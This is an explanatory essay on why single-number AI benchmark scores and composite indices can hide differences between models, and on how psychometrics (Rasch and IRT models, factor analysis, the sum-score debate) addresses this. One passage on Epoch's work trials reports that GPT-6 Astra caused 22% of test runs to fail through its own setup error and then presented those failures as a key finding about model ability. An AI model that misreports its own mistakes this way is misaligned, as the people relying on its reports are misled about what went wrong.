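# Single-score AI benchmarks: what they leave out and what psychometrics offers instead

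## What is a single-score benchmark, and what could it leave out?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is called an item, a term from educational testing, and graders usually mark each answer right or wrong. The published result is usually a single number for each model, the share of items it got right. Because one benchmark covers only a small part of what people use these systems for, some organisations combine results from many benchmarks into a single number called a composite index. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, each publish one.

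Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities with tests, has worked on this kind of compression since the early twentieth century. An IQ is also a single number, and psychologists have long argued about what it leaves out.

Models with similar scores on an index can perform quite differently on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 report from Epoch AI, Hong tested six models on work that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index with roughly equal scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

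The other case concerns what a model does when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second both on the firm's composite index and in factual accuracy. But when the model could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. Three weeks earlier, at the time of Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the lowest rate among leading models was 4%. The index does not show this difference, which would matter to someone who wants a system to look up facts.

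### From answers to an index

A benchmark run produces a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Psychometricians call it a response matrix. The invented example below has four items that require recalling a fact and four that require calculation. A 1 means a right answer. The last columns add a second benchmark, on coding, and an index that weights the two benchmarks equally.

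| Model | Recall items | Calculation items | Total score | Coding benchmark | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 50% | 75% | 62.5 |
| B | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 50% | 75% | 62.5 |
| C | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 75% | 50% | 62.5 |

Even the response matrix is a summary, because a zero can stand for a confident falsehood, a near miss or an honest "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 factual questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 50, it gives about 30 wrong answers and declines 20 questions. If the second guesses on 4%, it gives 2 wrong answers and declines 48. Their rows of ones and zeros could still be identical, and then no later analysis of those rows could distinguish the models. To capture the difference, graders have to record declined questions as a third outcome from the start.

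Adding up a row gives the total score but discards which items the model got right. Models A and B both score 50% with no right answers in common. When graders award partial credit, an average also hides how the credit is spread across the tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* gives an example from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office projects that Artificial Analysis grades against lists of criteria. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the one in Epoch's test, had the highest pass rate on the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the projects. An employer who needs finished work would want a different summary of those grades than one who is happy to correct a draft.

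The composite index is a weighted average, Σ *w<sub>b</sub>S<sub>b</sub>*, where *S<sub>b</sub>* is a model's score on benchmark *b* and *w<sub>b</sub>* is that benchmark's share of the total weight. This average also hides the differences between benchmarks, and all three invented models score 62.5. If the first benchmark carried four-fifths of the weight instead of half, model C would rise to 70 and the other two would fall to 55, without any change in the models' answers.

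Scores on real indices also change with the choice of tests. In September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the firm's index. Four weeks later the firm dropped three tests, added two and revised three others, and the same two models then scored 50 and 57. Each version of the index averages a different set of tasks that somebody had to choose, and neither version is wrong.

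The rebuilt version gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Refraining from wrong guesses counts for 5% of the total. If that component is simply 100 minus the guessing rate, the difference between guessing rates of 59% and 4% is worth 2.75 points on the index. A model could gain the same amount by scoring about 18 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that carries 15% of the weight. Any weighted average lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. This is reasonable when users can make the same trade, but otherwise misleading.

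### Four purposes

Every summary leaves out information, most of which nobody needs. An omission matters only when someone needs the missing information for a purpose. People use benchmark scores for at least four purposes: ranking models, tracking progress over the years, predicting how a model will do on new tasks, and explaining why it succeeds or fails.

A ranking puts models in a single order, so it needs a single number for each model, but the order may depend on how the tests are weighted. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. It had the best score on four of the index's nine tests, and those four carry 45% of the weight. If Carbon had led on all nine, any set of positive weights would have put it first. Because it didn't, its rank reflected Artificial Analysis's choice of weights as well as the model's answers. On the firm's separate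 index for coding agents, Carbon scored 59, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 62.

Tracking progress, unlike ranking models, requires scores from different years to be on the same scale, even though old benchmarks become too easy and drop out of use. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A single score is well suited to this kind of finding. Artificial Analysis evidently regards ranking and tracking as separate tasks, since it launched a Progress Index for long-term trends on the same day as its rebuilt Intelligence Index. But an overall trend can't show whether models are improving at the same rate in every area. The average could rise steadily even if models improved quickly at mathematics and slowly at office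 work.

A score is useful for prediction if it indicates how models will perform on tasks outside the benchmark. Epoch's 17-point gap is weak evidence against its index on this point, because it concerns one pair of models, and a score that predicts well across dozens of models can still be badly wrong about two of them. The index did better in the previous round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on Epoch's work, and the index had put them within a couple of points of each other. That round also had only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

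Explaining a model's performance is the most demanding use of a score. In Epoch's October round, a score of 65% meant that a model's output met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The percentage doesn't show what went wrong, so one has to read the work to find out. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues also saw a broader pattern, in which the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

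Sometimes it takes only a few steps to explain a change in an index score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on the coding-agent index in November. Artificial Analysis traced the fall to one component, a test of answering questions about software, on which the model had dropped 14 points because its answers more often omitted key facts. A developer could act on that finding, whereas the 3-point fall alone was only a reason to investigate.

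### What a score is a score of

Attributing a failure to "weak reasoning" explains it by something that nobody observes directly. Reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, a property of this kind that a test is meant to measure. A latent trait, or ability, is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model estimates from a test taker's answers. The latent trait may differ from the construct. Software will produce a number for the latent trait from any set of answers, but it takes further argument to show that the number measures reasoning rather than, say, familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

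Reliability is the share of the variation in scores across test takers that does not come from chance measurement error, such as which items happened to be on the test. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of 2024, runs from about 133 to 138, which corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. If that error is typical, it makes up about 2% of the variance across a wide field of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and reliability is 0.98. Among a handful of leaders whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it makes up more than half of the variance, and reliability falls to 0.44. The same index can therefore separate generations of models easily but be a poor guide to which of the two current best models is better.

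Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A score can be perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, a model that had memorised the answer key would get the same high mark on every run, but the mark would measure memorisation. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores may overstate what models can do at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on human performance, and some developers train their models towards the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that most benchmarks so far consist of narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematical problem, whereas a job is open-ended. These problems limit what one can infer from the scores but don't make them useless.

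### One ability or several?

A single number can be a valid measure of general ability only if there is a general ability to measure. Psychologists used correlations to study whether such an ability exists in people long before anyone tested a computer. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across test takers.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations among schoolchildren's results in several subjects. All the correlations were positive. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even musical talent and mathematics correlated at 0.51. Spearman proposed that every test result depends on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on a second ability specific to that test. Statisticians call a quantity like *g*, introduced to account for the correlations among many scores, a factor. A score's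 loading is how strongly it depends on that factor.

We can check Spearman's idea against his own data. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, then the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, *r<sub>ij</sub>* = *λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*. So for any four tests, *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> = *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub>, because both sides are the product of the same four loadings. For classics, French, mathematics and music, Spearman's figures give 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42 on the left and 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 on the right, which is close.

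Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, thought that intelligence appeared to be a single factor because researchers had used too few kinds of test. In the 1930s he gave university students more than fifty tests and developed methods for extracting several factors at once. Some clusters of tests correlated more strongly with one another than a single factor would allow. He interpreted these clusters as separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers, spatial visualisation and memory. On this view, testing should produce a profile of a person's scores across abilities, which an overall IQ obscures.

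Thurstone's primary abilities turned out to correlate with one another, which left room for a general factor above them, and Spearman came to accept that some groups of tests share abilities narrower than *g*. Many later psychologists settled on a hierarchy with both a general factor and narrower abilities. The dispute also showed that positive correlations between tests aren't enough to establish a single general ability, since they can also arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of several abilities.

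Both positions appear in AI indices. Epoch AI infers its index statistically from models' results on many overlapping benchmarks. It likens the index to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall while being very capable in its own field. But Epoch also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These use the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 170 means the performance on mathematics benchmarks expected of a model with a general score of 170. The separate versions can reverse the general index's ranking of two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 was ahead, 167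 to 164.

### The call for breakdowns

In a prominent 2023 paper in *Science*, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued that AI research relies too much on aggregate scores. Their two main recommendations were that researchers break performance down by the features of the problems that are likely to matter, instead of reporting only an overall figure, and that they release the result for every item so that others can run analyses the original researchers had not thought of.

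Benchmark publishers have made the most progress on breaking down overall scores. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's score on every test in its index, and Epoch has versions of its overall score for specific domains. However, these breakdowns are mostly by benchmark, and a benchmark's label only roughly indicates which abilities its items require. For example, a model may fail a coding task because it misread the instructions.

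Evaluators are less consistent about publishing item-level results. HELM, a Stanford evaluation project that began in 2022, publishes the models' answers to individual prompts. Companies that run commercial indices have a reason to withhold questions, because developers can train models on any that become public. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. It presents this as an improvement, and for fair ranking it is. Such a company could still release a table showing which items each model got right or wrong without releasing the questions. That would be enough for many of the statistical methods psychometricians use, including item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and the properties of the items together. But an outsider who found that two models failed on different items could not see what those items had in common.

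## When does a total score lose nothing?

A total score leaves out which items a test taker got right. Whether this matters depends on how ability affects the answers, which item response theory expresses as an equation. That equation determines whether the total is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that it keeps all the information about ability in the answers. If it is, the total gives as good an estimate of ability as the test taker's whole row of the response matrix. The mathematics is the same for people and AI models.

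### The Rasch model

The simplest of these equations comes from Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who published it in 1960. In his model the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b<sub>j</sub>*:

*P*(*x<sub>j</sub>* = 1) = exp(θ − *b<sub>j</sub>*) / (1 + exp(θ − *b<sub>j</sub>*))

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a right answer to item *j* and 0 for a wrong one, and exp(*z*) means the number *e* raised to the power *z*. The chance is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.88 when ability is two units higher. The model also assumes local independence, which means that among test takers of the same ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. We can therefore multiply the chances for the separate items to get the chance of a whole row of answers:

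*P*(row) = exp(θ*r*) × exp(−Σ *x<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*) / Π(1 + exp(θ − *b<sub>j</sub>*))

The letter *r* stands for the total, Σ *x<sub>j</sub>*. Ability and the answers appear together only in exp(θ*r*), and there the answers enter only through their total. The next factor depends on which items the test taker got right but doesn't contain θ, and the denominator is the same for every row. So if we divide the chance of one row by the chance of reaching the same total in any way at all, everything that contains θ cancels:

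*P*(row | *r*) = exp(−Σ *x<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*y*</sub> exp(−Σ *y<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*)

The sum over *y* covers every row with total *r*. Given the total, the pattern of answers is therefore equally likely for a weak test taker and a strong one, so it adds nothing to our estimate of ability.

Suppose a test has two items, with difficulties 0 and 2, and a test taker gets exactly one right. Under the Rasch model, the two possible response patterns have relative weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probability that the easy item was the one solved is 1/1.135 = 0.88. A test taker of ability 0 gets exactly one item right 50% of the time, and a test taker of ability 3 does so 29% of the time, but this probability is 0.88 for both. Given a total of one, solving the hard item is not evidence of higher ability, because the test taker also missed the easy item and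 the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly. If many test takers solve hard items and miss easy ones, however, the Rasch model is probably wrong for that test.

The converse also holds. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2025) recounts how Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model by assuming that the total is sufficient for a single ability, that the items are locally independent, and that their response curves rise smoothly with ability from 0 to 1. An unweighted total therefore keeps all the information about ability only if the items fit the Rasch model, and real items rarely do.

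### Unequal items and lucky guesses

The Rasch model treats every item as equally good at separating strong test takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, *a<sub>j</sub>*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty. It replaces θ − *b<sub>j</sub>* with *a<sub>j</sub>*(θ − *b<sub>j</sub>*). If we multiply the items' chances together as before, the factor that joins ability to the answers becomes

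exp(θ Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*)

The sufficient statistic is now the weighted sum Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, in which each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Take two items of difficulty 0 with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A test taker who solves only the first has a weighted score of 2, and the ability that makes this result most likely is 0.86. For someone who solves only the second, the weighted score is 0.5 and the ability is −0.86. Both have a total of 1, so the plain total loses the difference between them. The weights do not depend on difficulty, so this model justifies giving extra points for a benchmark's hard questions only if those questions also discriminate better.

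The weighted sum is sufficient only if we know the discriminations. In practice, analysts have to estimate them from a limited set of answers, and errors in the weights can reduce the score's accuracy more than weighting improves it.

Multiple-choice items raise another problem, because a test taker can pick the right option by luck. The three-parameter model adds a floor, *c<sub>j</sub>*, below which the chance of success never falls:

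*P*(*x<sub>j</sub>* = 1) = *c<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *c<sub>j</sub>*) × exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) / (1 + exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)), with *z<sub>j</sub>* = *a<sub>j</sub>*(θ − *b<sub>j</sub>*)

With four options, *c<sub>j</sub>* might be 0.25. The table shows the earlier items of difficulty 0 and 2, both with a discrimination of 1, and gives the probability that the easy item was the one answered correctly when exactly one of the two answers is right.

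| Ability | Without guessing | With a guessing floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

A very weak test taker mostly guesses, and is almost as likely to guess the hard item correctly as the easy one. A strong test taker usually gets the easy item right by knowing the answer. The pattern of right and wrong answers therefore carries information about ability that the total does not.

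No fixed set of weights can solve this, because the best weight for a right answer is *a<sub>j</sub>* exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) / (*c<sub>j</sub>* + exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)), which depends on the ability we are trying to estimate. For our items with a floor of 0.25, a right answer has a weight of 0.97 if the item is two units below the test taker's ability and 0.35 if it is two units above, where luck is a more plausible explanation. Lord (1967), in *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test*, studied the best weights under this model for the American college admission test. To use all the information, an analyst has to fit the model to the whole pattern of answers.

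### What a total still gets right

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the sufficiency proof in full and conclude that adding up right answers is justified only if the Rasch model holds. They recommend testing whether it fits before trusting aggregate benchmark scores. That requirement is too strict for ranking models, because a total can lose information and still put test takers in the right order on average.

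Grayson (1988) established this in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*. The result covers any test that meets three conditions: the answers are right or wrong and depend on a single trait, local independence holds, and the chance of success on each item never falls as the trait, θ, increases. The response curves can otherwise have any shape, so the theorem covers the two- and three-parameter models and many others. Grayson proved that for any two totals *k* and *m*, with *m* higher than *k*, the ratio *P*(*r* = *m* | θ) / *P*(*r* = *k* | θ) never falls as θ rises.

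We can see why from the odds of success on each item, *o<sub>j</sub>* = *P<sub>j</sub>* / (1 − *P<sub>j</sub>*). For three items, the chance of a total of 2 divided by the chance of a total of 1 is

(*o*<sub>1</sub>*o*<sub>2</sub> + *o*<sub>1</sub>*o*<sub>3</sub> + *o*<sub>2</sub>*o*<sub>3</sub>) / (*o*<sub>1</sub> + *o*<sub>2</sub> + *o*<sub>3</sub>)

If all three odds are 1, the ratio is 1. If one of them rises to 2, the ratio becomes 5/4. Raising any of the odds never lowers the ratio. Since greater ability never lowers any of the odds, it never lowers the ratio either. *A note on monotone likelihood ratio of the total score variable* (Ünlü, 2008) gives a short algebraic proof based on an inequality for sums of products like these, and corrects flaws in an earlier proof.

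So if we sort test takers into groups by their totals, a group with a higher total has at least as high an average ability and at least as large a share of members above any given ability level. Sijtsma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated test of 25 items whose discriminations ranged from 0.1 to 2.5. Even with items this unequal, the 26 groups were in the right order.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the order of any two individuals. On a test with one item of discrimination 3 and two of 0.5, a test taker who solves only the first item has a weighted score of 3, while one who solves only the other two has a weighted score of 1. The first test taker gets the higher ability estimate despite having the lower total. The theorem still holds because it averages over all the ways of reaching each total.

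The conditions can fail if an item's answer key is wrong, because models that know the right answer will be marked down and success on that item may become less likely as ability rises. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may miss all ten, which violates local independence. Partial credit causes a milder problem. According to Sijtsma and colleagues, the ordering is no longer certain when items have more than two score levels, but in simulations the errors were small and mostly between neighbouring totals.

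The requirements are looser for long tests. Sijtsma and colleagues also describe a theorem by William Stout that allows some items to have curves that dip and the test to depart slightly from a single trait. As long as the average of the curves rises steadily, a suitably rescaled total approaches the true ability as the test gets longer. For a benchmark with thousands of items that mostly measure one thing, adding up the item scores may lose too little information to matter.

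### Equal totals, different abilities

All these results assume that the answers depend on a single trait. If they depend on more than one, a long test doesn't help. For example, suppose two invented models, again called A and B, take a benchmark with 50 arithmetic items and 50 recall items.

| Model | Arithmetic | Recall | Total | Expected score on work that is 80% arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
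| A | 45/50 | 15/50 | 60% | 78% |
| B | 30/50 | 30/50 | 60% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, so A's expected score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. On work that is 80% recall, A's expected score would drop to 42%, while B's would stay at 60%. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between A and B, since each gap of 15 items is more than three standard errors wide.

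Suppose that the arithmetic items fit a Rasch model with ability θ<sub>1</sub>, and the recall items fit another with ability θ<sub>2</sub>. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the two subtotals, the factor that joins ability to the answers is now

exp(θ<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>)

The two subtotals together are sufficient for the two abilities, but their sum is not. If every item has a difficulty of 0, A's estimated abilities are 2.2 in arithmetic and −0.8 in recall, and B's are 0.4 in both. An analyst who fitted a single Rasch model to all 100 items would get 0.4 for both A and B. Replacing a percentage with an estimate of θ does not restore the difference if the statistical model includes only one ability.

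However, the overall total is sufficient again if recall ability differs from arithmetic ability by the same amount in every test taker, because the gap then acts like a change in the difficulty of the recall items. Whether a total loses anything therefore depends on the test takers as well as the test. Arithmetic and recall may be quite different skills, but a single total is enough for a group of models that improve at both by the same amount.

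Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, generalize the problem using a bifactor model, in which every item depends on a general ability and on a second ability specific to its benchmark. Their proposition is that if this describes the answers better than a separate single ability for each benchmark, the benchmark totals are not sufficient for an AI model's abilities. Two AI models could then have equal scores on every benchmark but different abilities. One might have more general ability and the other more of each specific ability, with the differences cancelling in the scores.

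This is more troubling than the example of A and B, because publishing a separate score for each benchmark would not reveal the difference, and publishing the answers to individual items might not either. If all the items in each benchmark depended on the general and specific abilities in the same proportion, the two models could have the same chance of success on every item. Item-level data help only when the proportions vary from item to item. The proposition shows only that such ties are possible. How often they occur and how large the hidden differences are depend on the data. Hardy and colleagues' analysis of more than 4,000 models favours a bifactor structure but does not establish what its factors mean.

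### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists usually call a total a sum score, and they disagree about how much justification it needs. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that adding up items is a very restrictive statistical model. They fitted a factor model in which every item had the same loading and the same amount of error, and its scores correlated perfectly with the totals. They concluded that researchers who use totals are relying on that model and should show that it fits.

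McNeish and Wolf's main example used six cognitive measures from 301 students, tested in the 1930s. Three were verbal and three measured speed at simple tasks such as counting dots. Factor scores estimate where each student stands on a factor, here in standard deviations from the average. When McNeish and Wolf let the loadings differ, two students with the same total received very different factor scores.

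| Student | Verbal scores | Speed scores | Total | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 6, 4 | 3, 5, 5 | 28 | 1.43 |
| Second | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 10, 7 | 28 | −0.88 |

The first student's scores total 15 on the verbal measures and 13 on the speed measures, and the second student's total 6 and 22. This is the same pattern as with models A and B, but in real data. The factor scores differ so much because the verbal measures had loadings of about 0.8 and the speed measures only about 0.2, so the score meant to represent cognitive ability was close to a verbal score. There is no obvious reason to consider the second student, who was much better on the speed measures, less able in general.

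The psychologists Widaman and Revelle made a related criticism in their reply. The six "items" were six whole tests, designed to measure two abilities, and a single factor fitted them badly, so neither the total nor the single factor score had a sound interpretation. They also disagreed with McNeish and Wolf that adding up items assumes equal loadings. In their view, if a single factor fits the items well, whether or not its loadings are equal, the total is a reasonable score, and the loadings determine only how to estimate its reliability. Totals also have a practical advantage, because their weights stay the same from study to study, while factor score weights change with the sample.

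McNeish and Wolf themselves found that two factors fitted much better than one. Within each group of three measures, totals and factor scores agreed closely, sharing 99% of their variance for the verbal measures and 96% for speed. Most of the problem in their example therefore came from adding two abilities together, and very little from weighting the items equally. Their warning about weights still matters somewhat where a decision depends on a cut-off, because students with the same speed total had factor scores spread over about half a standard deviation.

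Sijtsma and colleagues defended the total on broader grounds, arguing that Grayson's theorem gives it a mathematical justification that many psychometricians had overlooked. They also simulated answers from the two-parameter model, using known abilities, and compared plain totals with the abilities that standard software estimated. Totals correlated more highly with true ability in many conditions, and the estimates were never far ahead in the rest. When the true response curves differed from the shape the software assumed, totals often did much better. The likely reason is that the software also has to estimate the items' properties and can get them wrong.

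This defence still requires someone to check that the items measure one trait. McNeish's *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* responds that researchers seldom do. It cites a review of social psychology in which only 21% of 177 studies using established scales reported evidence of validity. For scales researchers had written themselves, the figure was 2% of 124. Hardy and colleagues similarly call the assumptions behind AI leaderboards "rarely validated".

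The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that a total can be adequate when a single trait accounts for the answers, and neither defends the overall total in the six-test example as a measure of one trait. For AI benchmarks, finding out how many abilities the items measure is therefore more urgent than refining the items' weights.

### Scores that measure and scores that define

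The discussion so far has treated a score as an attempt to measure an existing trait. Psychometricians call such a score reflective because the answers are supposed to reflect a trait that causes them. If mathematical ability causes success on algebra items, a model that gains ability should improve on all of them, including items nobody has written yet. The items are then interchangeable samples, so removing a few makes the measurement less precise without changing what it measures.

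In a formative score, by contrast, the parts define the score. The AEX index, one of Sijtsma and colleagues' examples, summarises the share prices of 25 large companies on the Amsterdam stock exchange. The index doesn't need a hidden trait that causes all the prices, and replacing one of the companies changes its definition. McNeish and Wolf acknowledge that simple addition is more like a formative score than the factor model they use to represent it, but they note that the two approaches often give similar results in practice.

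This difference affects what counts as a loss, because sufficiency concerns estimating something hidden and doesn't apply to a score that merely adds up its parts. If an employer's work is half arithmetic and half recall, 60% is the right prediction for both A and B, however many abilities are involved. The employer needs to know whether the tasks and their weights match the work. But the same 60% is a poor basis for saying that the two models have equal "reasoning ability", since that claim requires the answers to have a common cause. Borsboom, a defender of the sum score, had earlier argued that a total measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the answers.

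Some psychologists doubt that a common cause is needed to explain why scores rise together. In a network model, skills affect one another directly, as when better reading makes it easier to solve word problems. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated 500 networks of ten components each and found that totals still tracked the overall state of the networks. They call this result preliminary. If it holds up, a total could be a useful summary of an AI model's skills without measuring a common cause.

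AI indices are often open to both readings. Artificial Analysis's weighted average is constructed as a formative score, whereas Epoch AI's statistically inferred index is closer to a reflective one. Suppose a developer trains a model only on tasks like those in a coding test, and its index score rises. The rise is genuine if the score is read as formative, because coding is part of what the index adds up. If the score is read as reflective, the rise is misleading unless the broader capability has also improved, which the developer could check by looking for gains on tests unrelated to coding.

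## How does item response theory get more out of the same answers?

A total score sums each AI model's row of the response matrix. Item response theory (IRT) also uses the columns, because the passes and failures on an item are evidence of how hard it is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. IRT gives an ability estimate for each AI model, a margin of error that varies with ability, and a predicted chance of success for every cell of the matrix. Where those predictions are wrong, they can reveal items and AI models whose results a single ability does not explain. The usual output of IRT is still one number per AI model.

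### Fitting the curves

With σ(*z*) as shorthand for exp(*z*) / (1 + exp(*z*)), the three equations from the previous section and one extension look like this:

| IRT model | Chance of a right answer | Properties of each item |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | σ(θ − *b*) | difficulty *b* |
| Two-parameter | σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | difficulty, discrimination *a* |
| Three-parameter | *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | the same, plus a guessing floor *c* |
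| Four-parameter | *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | the same, plus a ceiling *d* |

The ceiling allows for items that even the strongest test takers sometimes miss, perhaps because the question is ambiguous.

Nobody knows the abilities or the item properties in advance, and each depends on the other. An item's failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out, because it matters whether weak or strong models failed it. A common solution, called marginal maximum likelihood, alternates between the two unknowns:

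1. Assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and give each item rough starting values, such as a high difficulty if most AI models failed it.
2. Treat the item values as correct, and work out from each AI model's row how probable each possible ability is.
3. Treat those probabilities as correct, and choose new values for each item that make its column of answers as probable as possible.
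4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop changing. Then hold the item values fixed and find the ability that best explains each row.

In the one- and two-parameter models, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected weighted score equals the actual one, Σ *a<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*. If three items have discriminations of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a test taker who gets two right has an estimated ability of 0.80, because the chances of success at that level (0.86, 0.69 and 0.45) add up to 2. In practice, analysts usually combine this calculation with the bell curve, which pulls the estimate slightly towards the average.

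The first step also sets the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no predictions, so zero is a convention. An ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the AI models used in the fitting, and a different set of models would give different numbers. Once the item values are fixed, though, we can compare AI models that took different items. If two models both score 50%, one on items of difficulty 1 and the other on items of difficulty −1, their abilities are 1 and −1.

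Some patterns of answers don't produce finite estimates for an item. If every AI model passes an item, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity, and if an item perfectly separates the strong models from the weak ones, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Analysts therefore add priors, which are assumptions that make extreme values improbable. Priors influence the estimates more when there are few AI models.

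Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to the existing answers, so analysts have to check whether the improvement justifies them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, rejected the assumption that all questions discriminate equally on all eight benchmarks they studied, but rarely found a case for adding a guessing floor or a ceiling. The choice of model may hardly affect the ranking. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. On a long test of fairly uniform tasks, then, the main benefit of IRT is unlikely to be a different ranking.

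### How precise is the estimate?

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how quickly other abilities become implausible as we move away from it. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the chance of a whole row changes with ability at the rate

ℓ′(θ) = Σ *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *P<sub>j</sub>*)

which is zero at the best-fitting ability. To see how sharp the peak is, we differentiate again. The answers *x<sub>j</sub>* are fixed, and *P<sub>j</sub>* rises with ability at the rate *a<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *P<sub>j</sub>*), so

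ℓ″(θ) = −Σ *a<sub>j</sub>*² *P<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *P<sub>j</sub>*)

Without its minus sign, this is the information function, *I*(θ). The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1/√*I*(θ).

An item provides the most information when its difficulty matches the test taker's ability. The chance of success is then 0.5, and an item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information. One hundred such items provide 25 units, which gives a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.20. The next table shows what happens as the ability of AI models rises above the difficulty of the same 100 items.

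| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 0.75 |

This happens when a benchmark becomes saturated. Two AI models with abilities 0 and 1 units above the items' difficulty differ by about 3.3 standard errors, so the test separates them easily. Two models 3 and 4 units above it are just as far apart in ability but differ by only 1.1 standard errors. For a model 3 units above the items, restoring a standard error of 0.20 would take about 550 items of the old difficulty, or 100 new items at the model's own level. A benchmark that is far too hard also separates models poorly, for the same reason.

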